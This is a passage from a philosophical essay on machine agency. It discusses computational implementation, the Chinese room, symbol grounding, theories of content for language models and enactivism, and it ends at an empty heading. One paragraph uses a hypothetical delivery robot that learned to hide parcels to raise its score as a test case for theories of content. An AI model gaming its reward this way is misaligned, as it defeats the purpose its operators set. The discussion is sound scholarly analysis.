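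Bishop's claim has much less force against agency, whatever the answer is for experience. Suppose an engineer alters the courier's comparison so that it returns B whatever values it receives. On a day when B is better, the courier might go through the same series of states as before, but B's being better is no longer the reason it chooses B. If the engineer had instead cut the wire that carries the command for route A, leaving the comparison intact, the courier would still have chosen B for its own reasons. Whether taking B is a choice depends partly on what the comparison would have returned in other circumstances. Chalmers similarly says that a videotape of his life could go through the same sequence of states as he did without being a cognitive system.

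### One gate, two functions

A simpler example avoids these replies because its device is perfectly reliable. Bishop and Nasuto take the example from a 2013 paper by Spencer and colleagues. A logic gate has two inputs and one output, each at either 0 or 5 volts, and the output is at 5 volts only if both inputs are.

| Inputs | Output | If 5 V is "true" | If 0 V is "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V, 0 V | 0 V | false, false → false | true, true → true |
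| 0 V, 5 V | 0 V | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| 5 V, 0 V | 0 V | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| 5 V, 5 V | 5 V | true, true → true | false, false → false |

The gate computes AND on the first reading, where the output is true only if both inputs are, and OR on the second, where the output is true if at least one input is. The gate itself is unchanged, and it satisfies every "would have" condition on both readings.

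Chalmers accepts that one system can implement several automata, but he thinks this is harmless because only a few physical systems implement any given complex automaton. But Shagrir (2012) argues in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that the leading theories of implementation still allow one system to implement several complex automata at once, each of which might be enough for a different mind. He thinks such cases undermine the claim that the right computation is sufficient for a mind.

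We can relabel agents in the same way. The courier picks the route with the higher value, 5 over 2. If we negate the values, it picks the route with the lower number, −5 over −2. An agent that maximises value therefore also minimises negated value. This relabelling is harmless because the courier prefers B to A under both descriptions.

A more troubling relabelling changes beliefs and desires together. The courier's memory holds a digit *d* for each route, which is 1 for A and 0 for B, and the courier computes

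value = 20 − minutes − 8*d*.

If *d* = 1 means "this route crosses the flower bed", the courier believes that A crosses the flowers, and it dislikes damage. But suppose *d* = 0 means "this route crosses the flower bed", and let *h* = 1 − *d*. The same formula becomes

value = 12 − minutes + 8*h*.

On this reading, the courier believes that route B crosses the flowers, and it awards itself 8 points for crushing them. Route A is still worth 12 − 10 = 2, and route B is worth 12 − 15 + 8 = 5. The two couriers would behave identically in every case, and examining the chip alone could not show which one we have.

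Connections to the outside world narrow the choice of reading. Suppose one of the gate's inputs is at 5 volts when a door is open, the other is at 5 volts when a window is open, and 5 volts at the output sounds an alarm. On the AND reading, the alarm sounds if the door and the window are open. On the OR reading, it is silent if the door or the window is closed. These are two ways of stating the same fact.

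The courier's digit is similar. If the courier's camera sets *d* to 1 whenever there are flowers on a route, the courier is wrong about flowers every time on the second reading and right on the first. This is a good reason to prefer the first reading, but it depends on a link between the digit and the flowers. The gate argument therefore shows that the computation inside a system doesn't settle what the system wants, but leaves open whether something else does.

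### Computation as a function

Mechanistic theories of computation try to determine whether a device computes from its function, not from an observer's interpretation. Ritchie and Piccinini (2018) say in *Computational implementation* that digital computers seem to compute and rocks don't, and that a theory should explain why. Piccinini answers that a computing system is a mechanism with the function of manipulating states according to a rule that depends on differences between the states, not on their material. A rock has no such function. A logic gate, for example, may have the function of giving a high output only when both inputs are high, and its users add the labels "true" and "false".

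Critics reply that a mechanism's function doesn't settle which computation it performs. Lerchner imagines a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. It could be playing a tune forwards, playing it backwards or listing share prices, and he thinks nothing in the device determines which. Bishop and Nasuto describe a chess program that controls a strip of coloured lights in an art installation. They accept that natural selection can give a mechanism a function, such as helping an animal survive, but argue that someone still has to decide which physical states to group together as one computational state.

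Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, agree that labels such as "1" and "tune" depend on an observer, but deny that the underlying causal organisation does. A single series of voltages fits many descriptions, but a real mechanism also responds to interference in a definite way. Whether a voltage opens the next transistor doesn't depend on what anyone calls the voltage. They propose that a computational property belongs to the system itself only if it stays the same when the labels change, as a triangle's angles do when we swap the axes of the graph it is drawn on.

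By this test, the courier's switch from A to B when the penalty passes 5 is a fact about the courier, but its concern for flowers is not if we consider only the chip. However, Ma and Kanai allow a system's causal relations to its environment to count as part of its organisation, so the courier's link to its environment through the camera can help determine what it is concerned with.

Bishop and Nasuto answer that "the right causal organisation" is itself an abstract type, and that someone has to decide which systems belong to it. The same is true of "storm" and "metabolism", yet storms don't need an observer, so this doesn't show that causal organisation needs one. Bishop and Nasuto also hold that minds depend on metabolic self-maintenance, so they can't treat every type as a mere description.

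Schweizer accepts that whether a system implements a computation is purely a matter of how an observer describes the system. He argues that we should reject the version of computationalism this threatens anyway. We would then have to give up the claim that agency just is computation, but we could still use computational models to explain how agents work.

The mechanistic reply seems to preserve the facts that agency requires, such as what a system would do if its surroundings or stored values changed. But it doesn't make every computing mechanism an agent. Bishop and Nasuto note that Piccinini treats agency as a further property that needs its own explanation, and that Marcin Miłkowski, another mechanist, restricts agency to particular computational architectures.

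### Hardware, program or running system

If the courier acts, we should be able to say which thing is acting. It can't be the program considered as an abstract set of rules, because rules, even written down, do nothing until a machine follows them.

The hardware moves, but it is also a poor candidate for the agent. The same chip and wheels could later run a security patrol with different goals and plans, and one computer could control fifty couriers at once. Chalmers considers a computer that runs two complex AI programs at the same time and says we should expect two minds. He suggests ascribing a mind to the pair of a physical system and the automaton it implements. By the same reasoning, the agent is the running system, meaning the hardware as organised by a particular program with its current memory.

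This also helps with the case of the scientist who opens the climber's hands by remote control. The movement was well guided, but we needed to know whether the guidance belonged to the climber. Suppose the courier's wheels are in the street but its planner runs in a data centre. The planner sends commands to the wheels and receives errors back, so it is natural to count both as parts of one agent. In the climber's case, the corrections come from the scientist's plan, so the scientist is the agent who opens the hands. The rule needs some refinement, because the road also affects the errors and nobody thinks it is part of the courier. We could require that a part of the agent help to store the plan, compare it with what is happening or carry out the corrections.

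Running systems can also divide, unlike people. Suppose an engineer copies the courier's program and memory into a second robot at the same junction. Each robot now has a plan to take route B, tracks its own position and corrects its own steering, so there are two agents. Both also have a record of choosing route B that morning, although only one choice took place. If the engineer had destroyed the first robot while making the copy, we might say that the courier had moved to a new body. With both running, it is hard to say which one made the choice, even though each is carrying it out.

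## Can the processing of symbols be about anything?

The courier robot stores a digit for each route, and its engineer reads a 1 as "this route crosses the flower bed". The chip would run the same program if the 1 meant something else, or nothing at all. This matters for agency because an intention is an intention to do something. A woman who intends to hail a taxi has a state that represents hailing a taxi, and philosophers call what a state represents its content. If none of the robot's states has content, it can't intend to take route B, however well it compares its options, keeps its plans and corrects its steering.

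### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that a program can't supply content is in Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He was responding to a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Most people would infer that he didn't eat it. Schank's program could give the same answer because it stored general information about restaurants. Some enthusiasts concluded that such a program literally understands stories.

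To test this, Searle imagines doing the program's work himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for choosing which symbols to pass back, based only on the symbols' shapes. Unknown to him, the batches are some background information, a story and a list of questions, and the symbols he passes back are answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer running the program wouldn't either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

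Applied to agency, the argument is:

1. A program manipulates symbols according to their shapes alone.
2. Beliefs, desires and intentions have content.
3. Manipulating symbols according to their shapes is not enough to give anything content.
4. So running a program is not enough for having beliefs, desires or intentions.

Searle uses the room as evidence for step 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* also describes a broader conclusion, that human minds are not computational systems at all. That conclusion doesn't follow from these steps, since a brain might need both computation and something else to think.

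Chalmers has parodied this kind of reasoning. A recipe is a string of symbols, and no string of symbols is crumbly, but following a recipe can produce a crumbly cake. Similarly, a program on paper may have no content, but a machine that runs it is a physical system whose causes and effects might include whatever is needed for content. Searle replies that any such effects are irrelevant to the program, because the same program could run on a machine that lacked them. This reply works only if some machine could run the program without having content, which is what the Chinese room was supposed to show.

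Searle also presents a dilemma about the phrase "information processing". If it means dealing with meanings, as people do when they read a story, then computers don't process information. If it means only that something goes in, changes and comes out, then computers do process information, but so do stomachs and rainstorms, and the phrase doesn't help explain minds. Anyone who thinks agency is information processing therefore needs a sense of "information" that excludes rainstorms but doesn't assume a mind.

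### Searle's answers to his critics

According to the systems reply, the man is only part of a larger system that includes the rule book and the scratch paper, and the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the calculations in his head. He would then contain the whole system, yet he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle adds that if having a program between input and output were enough for understanding, we would have to say that stomachs understand too.

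The memorisation argument assumes that if anything inside the man understood Chinese, the man would understand it. But if one computer can run two programs that amount to two minds, as Chalmers thinks, then a man might run a second system in his head without sharing its beliefs. He can't tell us in English what the customer ordered, but if we ask in Chinese, the right answer comes back. Searle insists that the second system knows only which squiggle follows which, but his critics deny this. So the systems reply shows a gap in his argument, but it gives no reason to think that the system understands.

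The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle says this concedes that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some he sends out move the limbs, but he doesn't know this. He sees nothing through the camera, and he "doesn't intend to move the robot's arm". He concludes that the robot has no such intention either.

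Searle is right about the concession. But the man's ignorance doesn't show that the symbols are about nothing. No nerve cell in the woman's brain intends to hail a taxi, and none knows what its signals are for. Suppose a certain symbol reaches the man whenever a hamburger is in front of the camera, and the robot's hand closes on the hamburger as a result. The symbol is then linked to hamburgers whether or not he knows it. He can't tell by introspection whether this is the kind of link that gives a symbol content.

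In the brain simulator reply, the program copies the nerve firings of a Chinese speaker reading the story. Searle replaces the computer with a network of water pipes. The man follows instructions to open and close valves, each connection corresponds to a synapse, and Chinese answers come out at the end. Searle thinks that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that the simulation omits the brain's power to produce states with content. He compares this power to photosynthesis, which depends on chemistry, but allows that Martians with a different chemistry might also have the power to produce such states.

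But Searle doesn't explain how nerve cells produce content or what the pipes lack. Suppose surgeons replaced the woman's nerve cells one at a time with devices that sent the same signals at the same moments. She would still hail taxis and talk about them. If the devices lacked the power Searle describes, her thoughts would at some point stop being about taxis, although her behaviour and the organisation of her brain would be the same as before. This may be possible, but the pipe example gives us little reason to believe it, because a human brain has roughly a hundred trillion synapses and our intuitions about plumbing on that scale are unreliable.

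### Content, understanding and consciousness

Searle's example is about understanding, but an intention requires only content, which is less demanding. On most theories, a frog's brain has a state that represents flies and guides its tongue towards them. The frog doesn't understand what flies are the way even a child does. Understanding involves connecting many facts and using them to explain, infer and answer new questions, and it comes in degrees. Searle says he understands French stories less well than English ones, and German ones even less well. He also notes that "understanding" implies success, whereas a state can have content and be false.

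The man in the room has no experience of grasping what the symbols mean, and much of the example's appeal may come from this. But a state can have content without being conscious at the time. A woman who intends to catch the night train tomorrow still has that intention during a dreamless sleep, and it is still about the train even though she isn't experiencing anything.

Some philosophers nevertheless think that all content ultimately depends on experience. On their view, a being that had never been conscious would have no intentions, even if it behaved exactly as we do. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), set such theories aside because it is hard to tell whether an AI system has experiences, and consider only theories that explain content in terms of physical processes. This is a reasonable way to make progress, but their conclusions depend on the assumption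 that content doesn't require consciousness.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Even if the Chinese room doesn't prove that programs lack content, computationalists still have to explain where the content comes from. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) gives the example of a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Someone trying to learn Chinese from it as a second language would go from one meaningless string to another. She might eventually crack the code, as scholars have done with ancient scripts, but only by relying on her first language and her experience of the world. Harnad thinks it would be impossible to learn Chinese as a *first* language this way, and he compares that task to the one facing a system that has only symbols.

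His argument concerns symbol systems in a strict sense, where the symbols have arbitrary shapes, explicit rules combine them by shape alone, and we can systematically interpret the results. A thermostat isn't a symbol system because no rule is written anywhere inside it, even though we can describe it as following the rule "turn on the heating below 70 degrees".

The standard answer is that symbols get their meaning when we connect the system to the world "in the right way". Harnad objects that this treats the hard part as if it were as simple as plugging in a camera. To connect the symbol "horse" to horses, a system must be able to recognize horses of any size, in any position, and tell them apart from donkeys.

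Harnad proposed that a system first keep copies of the patterns that objects produce on its sensors, which it can use to compare how alike two objects look. It then learns which features of these patterns distinguish horses from everything it might confuse with them. The name "horse" attaches to whatever has those features. Other symbols get their meaning from combinations of such names, so a system that can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the description "a horse with stripes". Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn the distinguishing features, and they have since become very good at this.

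Harnad's proposal explains how a symbol could have a stable connection with things outside the system. But suppose the horse detector also responds to donkeys in fog. We would like to say that the system has mistaken a donkey for a horse, but its symbol could instead mean "horse or donkey in fog", in which case it made no mistake. The proposal also needs an account of which connections determine a symbol's meaning.

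### Borrowed meaning

Searle thinks that any content a computer appears to have is in the minds of its programmers and users. Its intentionality would then be derived, like a map's, rather than original, like that of a person's thoughts. On this view, if the courier's digit is about flowers, that is only because an engineer decided it would be.

Dennett replied in a 1987 essay, *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality*, that human intentionality is derived too. He describes a vending machine built to accept American quarters that also accepts Panamanian quarter-balboas, because they set off the same mechanism. In the United States, the machine makes a mistake if it accepts a balboa. But if its owners move it to Panama to collect balboas, the same internal state detects them correctly. The state's meaning depends on the machine's purpose, which nothing inside the machine determines.

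Dennett then imagines someone who wants to survive for several centuries in a frozen state, and who builds a robot to carry his capsule around, find energy and avoid danger. The robot must set many of its own goals, since its maker can't foresee what it will meet, but its maker's purpose explains why it has any goals at all. Searle would have to say that the robot's intentionality is derived. Dennett points out that biologists describe our bodies similarly, as machines that natural selection shaped to preserve genes. If the robot's goals are derived because of how it came about, so are ours.

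Evolution has no thoughts, so it can't assign meanings the way a mapmaker decides that a blue line stands for a river. This is a good objection to calling the content of human thoughts "derived". But it implies that this content came from a process without thoughts, and Searle would then need to explain why only evolution could produce it, since training a neural network also shapes internal states according to their effects.

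Dennett's argument therefore shows that being made for a purpose doesn't prevent a machine from having intentionality of its own, though it doesn't show that machines have it. A better test is whether a state's content depends on someone continuing to interpret it. If everyone forgot what the blue lines on a map and the courier's digit meant, the map would no longer guide anyone to a river, but the courier would still steer around the flowers.

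### What gives a state its content

Theories of content aim to explain which physical facts make a state about one thing and not another, and they have to allow for error. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of a frog whose brain state occurs when a fly passes and occasionally when a bee does. If the state represented whatever caused it, it would mean "fly or bee" and could never be wrong, which would make it just an effect, like a footprint.

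**Informational theories** start from the fact that one thing can be a sign of another, as smoke is of fire. Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that something is so if, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability that it is so is 1. A working thermometer carries information about temperature in this sense. But this definition rules out error, because a state can't carry the information that there is a fire when there isn't one. Dretske therefore said that a state represents whatever it carried information about while a creature was learning to use it. If something else triggers the state later, the creature has made a mistake. This account is hard to apply because learning often has no clear end.

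**Causal theories** focus on what produces the state. Fodor considered someone whose concept of a zebra is activated by zebras but also, sometimes, by a mule painted to look like one. He argued that if zebras didn't activate the concept, painted mules wouldn't either, but zebras would still activate it if painted mules didn't. So the concept means "zebra", and applying it to the mule is an error.

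**Structural theories** explain representation by resemblance between patterns of relations. Distances between dots on a map match distances between towns, and connections between place cells in a rat's hippocampus match distances between places. A map can be wrong because the match can be imperfect, as when two towns are swapped. But such matches are everywhere, so resemblance alone would make almost everything represent almost everything else, much as loose definitions of implementation imply that rocks compute. Most defenders therefore add that the system must use the match to succeed at something.

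**Functional theories**, which philosophers call teleosemantic, say that a state represents what it is supposed to track. In living things, natural selection determines what that is. Ancestors of today's frogs survived because a certain brain state helped them catch flies, so the state represents flies, and a frog that snaps at a bee has made an error. Critics question whether such a function is precise enough to settle what the state represents, since the flies were also small, dark and moving. The philosopher Karen Neander argues that the corresponding state in a toad represents something small, dark and moving. If she is right, a toad that snaps at a moving pellet has seen it correctly, even though the pellet isn't food.

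To apply these theories to the courier, suppose its camera misclassifies some red litter on route B as flowers and sets the digit for that route to 1.

| Theory | Why a 1 means "flowers" | Why the litter causes an error |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | While the engineers were adjusting the camera, a 1 appeared only where there were flowers | The 1 now appears where there are none |
| Causal | Flowers cause a 1 | Litter causes a 1 only because flowers do |
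| Structural | The pattern of 1s on the courier's map matches the positions of the flower beds, and safe deliveries depend on this match | The extra 1 makes the match worse |
| Functional | The engineers kept this circuit because it detected flowers | The circuit is not doing what it is for |

All four theories rule out the rival reading, in which a 0 means "flowers" and the courier enjoys crushing them. Once we know that a 1 means "flowers", we can infer that the courier avoids them, because the program subtracts 8 points.

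These theories also offer a way out of Searle's dilemma about information. A rainstorm has inputs and outputs, but no internal state that it uses to track something else and that can be wrong about it. However, the theories support only a modified version of the claim that agency is information processing. Two couriers could run the same program and have different beliefs because their cameras respond to different things. If content depends on such connections, running the right program isn't enough for having an intention unless those connections count as part of the computation.

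### What a language model's states represent

A language model trained only on text is a harder case than a robot with a camera. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that such a system can't learn meanings. They imagine a very clever octopus listening in on an undersea cable between two islands. It learns which messages tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It can keep up small talk about coconuts, but it has never come across a coconut and can't connect the word to one.

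Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models satisfy the main conditions on representation. Their central example is Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the network learned to predict legal moves. Its internal activity carries information about the board, since probes like those in the Sokoban experiments could use it to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered the activity for particular squares, the network predicted moves that suited the altered board, which shows that it uses this information.

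Goldstein and Levinstein argue that other research supports the remaining conditions. Models trained on text represent colour words in a pattern that partly matches how similar the colours look to people. And training resembles natural selection in that it keeps internal changes that reduce errors.

In reply to the octopus argument, they point out that the links between a state and what it represents can be indirect. Cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing shapes the model. A barometer reading represents a coming storm even though the storm doesn't cause it, because a drop in air pressure causes both. A capable enough system could also form hypotheses about what produces the text it receives, as scientists do about particles they can't see. Shai and colleagues found some evidence for this. When they trained networks on sequences from a process with hidden states, the networks'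 activity came to encode the probability of each one.

The Othello result is less general than it may seem. The network apparently relies partly on many local rules rather than a single tidy model of the game. Also, the list of moves determines an Othello position, so the network could compute it from text alone, whereas text doesn't determine a city's location in the same way. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that their conditions come in degrees and that a robot vacuum cleaner may satisfy some of them to a small extent.

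Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, examines the structural theory more closely. The match between a model's colour words and real colours may be a side effect. People use "turquoise" and "navy" in ways that reflect how the colours look, so a model that copied only these patterns of use would end up resembling the colours too. Williams therefore sets two conditions:

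- **Causal sensitivity:** later processing must depend on the relations between the internal states. If the exact shades of someone's nerve cells happened to match some pattern in the world, they still wouldn't represent it, because the brain doesn't respond to their shades.
- **Success relevance:** the system must do better at its tasks because its internal states match the thing in question. Distances between states in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids, but this wouldn't help the frog.

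There is some evidence for causal sensitivity. Merullo and colleagues found that a model answers "Warsaw" when asked for Poland's capital partly by adding a particular set of numbers to its internal activity. Adding the same numbers while the model was processing "China" tended to produce "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so this addition is only part of what happens.

Success relevance is harder to establish because it depends on the model's task. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone has heard the news yet. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. Williams thinks a model's training determines its task. In the first stage of training, models learn only to predict text, so a false but likely continuation counts as a success. Many models then receive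 further training based on people's ratings of their answers. If the raters reward accuracy, the truth of the answers helps explain why the model gives them.

In ordinary writing, "Australia" may appear with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", so word patterns can differ from the facts. Researchers could adjust a model's internal states to match the facts more closely, then the word patterns, and see which adjustment improves its performance. Chen and colleagues did part of this experiment. When they pushed a model's activity away from a city's true coordinates, the model became worse at naming the city's country. But they didn't test the rival explanation, based on word patterns. They also scored the answers by their truth, although the models had learned only to predict text. Williams concludes that text-only models could represent the world, but that nobody has yet shown that they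 do.

Researchers can also test whether a model's mistakes are errors of representation. Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" instead of "are". Millière and Buckner suggest using a probe to check whether the model's activity encodes the subject as singular. If it does, researchers can change the encoding to plural and see whether the model now writes "are", which would be evidence that it got the verb wrong because it had misrepresented the subject. The test still requires a theory of content to determine what the state is supposed to represent.

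### Functions from training or from use

Williams's approach and the functional theory both depend on a system's history. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, proposes relying on present use instead. If people deploy a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is its function, even if its training only rewarded predicting text. An internal part has the function of doing whatever helps the system do this. So if a state helps the chatbot answer correctly by carrying information about capitals, it represents capitals, and it misrepresents them when it fails to carry that information.

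A part can have a function even if nobody knows the part exists. Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist cracking. The Romans couldn't have known this, but they wanted durable harbours. The abstract argues that this purpose gave the minerals the function of forming such plates. Similarly, engineers can give functions to parts of a network that they have never examined.

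The proposal suits engineers, who usually want to know why a model succeeds or fails at its current job. It is less suited to deciding whether a machine has intentions of its own. If content depends on what users want, it is partly derived, as Searle argued. If two companies used identical copies of a model for different purposes, the same state could also have different content in each copy. The most serious problem concerns unwanted goals. Suppose a delivery robot has learned to hide parcels because this raises its score. No one deployed it to do that, so on this account the state behind the behaviour would count at most as a malfunction. Yet we have good reason to say that the state represents hiding parcels. A theory that bases content on training allows for this, because the training rewarded hiding parcels.

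### When is a state a goal?

Most of this research concerns states that track how things are, such as the position of the pieces on a board, and these are at best like beliefs. An agent also needs states that represent how things are to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor treated beliefs and desires as relations to inner symbols, so the same symbol could occur in both. "The parcel is at number 12" might express what the courier believes or what it is trying to bring about. Since the content is the same in both cases, something other than content must make one of them a goal.

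Philosophers usually explain the difference by what they call direction of fit. For example, a thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 18 has two states that concern the room's temperature, a sensor reading of 18 and a setting of 20. If the reading doesn't match the room's temperature, it is wrong and should change. When the setting doesn't match, the thermostat changes the room's temperature instead, because the setting is a goal and a mismatch makes it unfulfilled rather than false.

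This isn't enough for a desire or an intention, or else thermostats would have them. McCarthy accepted that thermostats have beliefs. Searle replied that this result refutes any theory that implies it, because the study of the mind begins from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. A more moderate response is that direction of fit distinguishes goals from beliefs in systems complex enough to have either.

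The theories of content also need adjusting for goals. A belief about ice cream typically has ice cream among its causes, but a desire for ice cream may arise when there is none nearby. Goldstein and Levinstein note that a causal theory can look at effects instead, since the desire tends to cause a person to eat ice cream. But it also tends to cause sticky fingers, which she doesn't want. The test for guidance distinguishes these effects when applied to outcomes instead of movements. She adjusts her behaviour to get ice cream, looking for another shop if the first is closed, but she doesn't try to make her fingers sticky if they stay clean.

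Patrick Butlin sets a higher standard for desires. According to Millière and Buckner, he thinks a system is an agent if it can learn to select outputs because they help it reach a goal over several steps. To have desires, it must also have learned a coherent set of goals and use them in practical reasoning. Most agents built from language models have goals that their designers specified, so he thinks they don't have desires. The requirement that goals be learned seems too strict, since evolution gave people some of theirs, such as avoiding pain. The requirement that a system reason from its goals is more plausible, because a state that never affects how a system chooses means or responds to obstacles is hard to recognise as a goal.

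The planned routes in the Sokoban network show how hard the distinction can be to draw in practice. A pattern that stands for "push the box left from here" could be a plan, which the network is supposed to carry out, or a prediction of its own next moves. Changing the pattern changed the route, which favours a plan. A further test would be to prevent the push. The network should revise the pattern in either case, but if the pattern were part of a plan, the network should also look for another way to get the box to its target.

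## Does agency need a living body?

Suppose the Sokoban network passes that test and looks for another route whenever something blocks the first one. If it never gets the box to its target, it starts the next puzzle unchanged, whereas a bacterium that never finds sugar dies. Philosophers called enactivists think this difference helps decide which of them is an agent. They hold that minds arise from the activity of systems that have to keep themselves going, and the only clear examples so far are living things. If they are right, a program could compare its options, keep its plans and represent the world correctly and still not act, because nothing would matter to it.

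### How a cell makes itself

A cell in a pond takes in nutrients and turns them into proteins, fats and other molecules. Some of these form a membrane that separates the cell from the pond. The membrane lets nutrients in and waste out, which keeps conditions inside suitable for the reactions that make more membrane. These reactions would stop if the membrane didn't keep the molecules from drifting apart, and the membrane would decay if the reactions didn't renew it. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who developed this idea in the 1970s, called this self-production autopoiesis.

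Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, bases a theory of agency on the fact that organisms make their own parts. A cell's enzymes, the proteins that speed up its reactions, together make the cell's enzymes. Candle flames and hurricanes also sustain themselves for a while, but they don't make their own parts. Jaeger concludes that an organism's first goal is to stay alive, and that nobody had to give it this goal. He argues that a program's goals always come from someone else, even if engineers specify them only indirectly through training data.

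### Three conditions

In 2009, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, started from what most definitions of agency have in common, which is that a system does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. They drew three conditions from this description and argued that a system is an agent if and only if it meets them all:

- **Individuality:** the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings, so its boundary doesn't depend on how an observer groups things.
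- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is the active source of its interaction with the environment.
- **Normativity:** the system regulates the interaction according to norms of its own, which it can fail to meet.

They tested the conditions on five cases:

| Case | An individual? | Source of the interaction? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
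| Cell absorbing sugar passively | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent must be an individual, with a boundary that doesn't depend on an observer. They compare a robot to a "workplace" made up of a pen, a lamp and a computer, which form a unit only because someone finds it useful to group them. The robot's parts are bolted together, but what counts as the robot still depends on what its designer or user wants from it. If an agent's boundary always depended on an observer, they argue, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. A cell avoids this regress because it makes its own boundary.

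But a robot can have a definite boundary without producing that boundary itself. Cause and effect determine which parts belong to the loop that carries out and corrects the courier robot's plan, whether or not anyone is observing it.

It is also hard to say what makes a system the source of an interaction. It can't be supplying the energy, because a gliding bird acts although the wind does most of the work. Nor can it be having the greater influence on what happens, since gravity dominates the descent of someone who dives off a cliff as much as that of someone who falls. Barandiaran and colleagues look instead at what changes the conditions of the interaction. In their notation,

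d*S*/d*t* = *F*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*<sub>T</sub>(*S*), where *p* is among the conditions in *Q*.

Here *S* is the state of the agent, *E* is the state of its environment, and *Q* is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The equations for *S* and *E* are symmetric, since how each changes depends on both. The equation for *p* breaks the symmetry, because for some period *T* the agent's state changes one of the conditions. When the diver jumps, her leg muscles take her from standing on rock to free fall. If she had slipped, her muscles would not have caused that change.

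A courier that steers around a flower bed seems to meet this condition, so the case against machines depends mainly on norms.

### Whose goal is it?

A bacterium can fail to find food in a way that a planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. Calling something a failure requires a standard, and an observer can always supply one, for example by saying that a river fails if it dries up before it reaches the sea. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore require a standard that comes from the system's own organisation. Sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad because its network of reactions would continue with one and collapse with the other, whatever anyone thinks about it. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whose work inspired this approach, wrote of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal". A thermostat, by contrast, lasts just as well in a cold room. The temperature matters only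 to the people there, so the goal of keeping the room warm is theirs.

Barandiaran and colleagues combine these ideas in a definition. In simplified form, a system is an agent in a particular interaction if and only if:

- it is a network of processes, each of which depends on another, supports another, and would tend to run down without the rest;
- the network depends on certain conditions in its environment;
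- the system changes the interaction in ways that help to maintain some of these processes.

Even sympathetic writers disagree about the step from what keeps a system going to what it ought to do. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, traces it to a 2002 paper by Andreas Weber and Varela, and finds a problematic ambiguity in how enactivists define value and norm. Oxygen keeps a candle flame going, for example, but it would be odd to say that a flame ought to have oxygen. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, agree that persistence is too easy a test. They reserve agency for self-maintaining systems that also adjust their dealings with the environment in anticipation of possible futures. They agree with computationalists that agents need some internal way of selecting among possibilities. They also deny that every organism can be distinguished from every possible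 machine just by having a purpose of its own.

Many human goals have little to do with staying alive. Someone on hunger strike acts on a goal of her own, though it may kill her. Enactivists can account for her, because Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, describe another self-sustaining network, made up of habits. People shape themselves by acting, and their habits come to form an identity that sets norms for what they do next. On this account, the hunger striker risks her body to preserve who she is. That is plausible, but it means that agency doesn't require a living body. If a network of habits can give a person goals, we need a reason why it couldn't give a machine goals too.

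A person kept alive by machines raises a similar problem. Suppose a paralysed man depends on a ventilator and a feeding tube, and writes letters by moving his eyes. He plainly acts when he writes. Barandiaran and colleagues can agree, since their definition applies to one interaction at a time. He is the source of his letters, even though he isn't the source of his breathing, just as a patient in surgery isn't the source of the operation. His cells also still maintain themselves, with outside help that differs only in degree from the help everyone needs. So the example refutes only the claim that agents must keep themselves alive unaided.

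The objection is stronger if we imagine machines taking over the work of his cells as well, while he goes on writing for the same reasons. An enactivist must then either say that he has stopped acting, which is hard to believe, or base his agency on his habits and commitments alone. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, notes that the three conditions don't mention being alive, and argues that this approach can establish the agency of groups and of people combined with machines.

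Another reply is that norms can come from learning or natural selection. Both can determine what an internal state is supposed to do, as functional theories of content emphasise. Enactivists will answer that this gives the state a standard but doesn't make the standard matter to the system. Merely insisting that selection or training is enough denies the enactivists' premise without arguing against it.

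A better argument starts from Jaeger's own admission that some organisms sacrifice themselves. He explains most such cases by the benefit to offspring, relatives or other members of the species. A honeybee that dies after stinging a bear has a goal that can't come from its own survival, but from selection that favoured bees that defended their hives. An enactivist could say that the self-maintaining system is the hive, but then the goal is the hive's, not the bee's. If the goal is the bee's own, a system's goals don't have to serve its survival, and it becomes much harder to rule out goals that come from training.

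### Programs and enzymes

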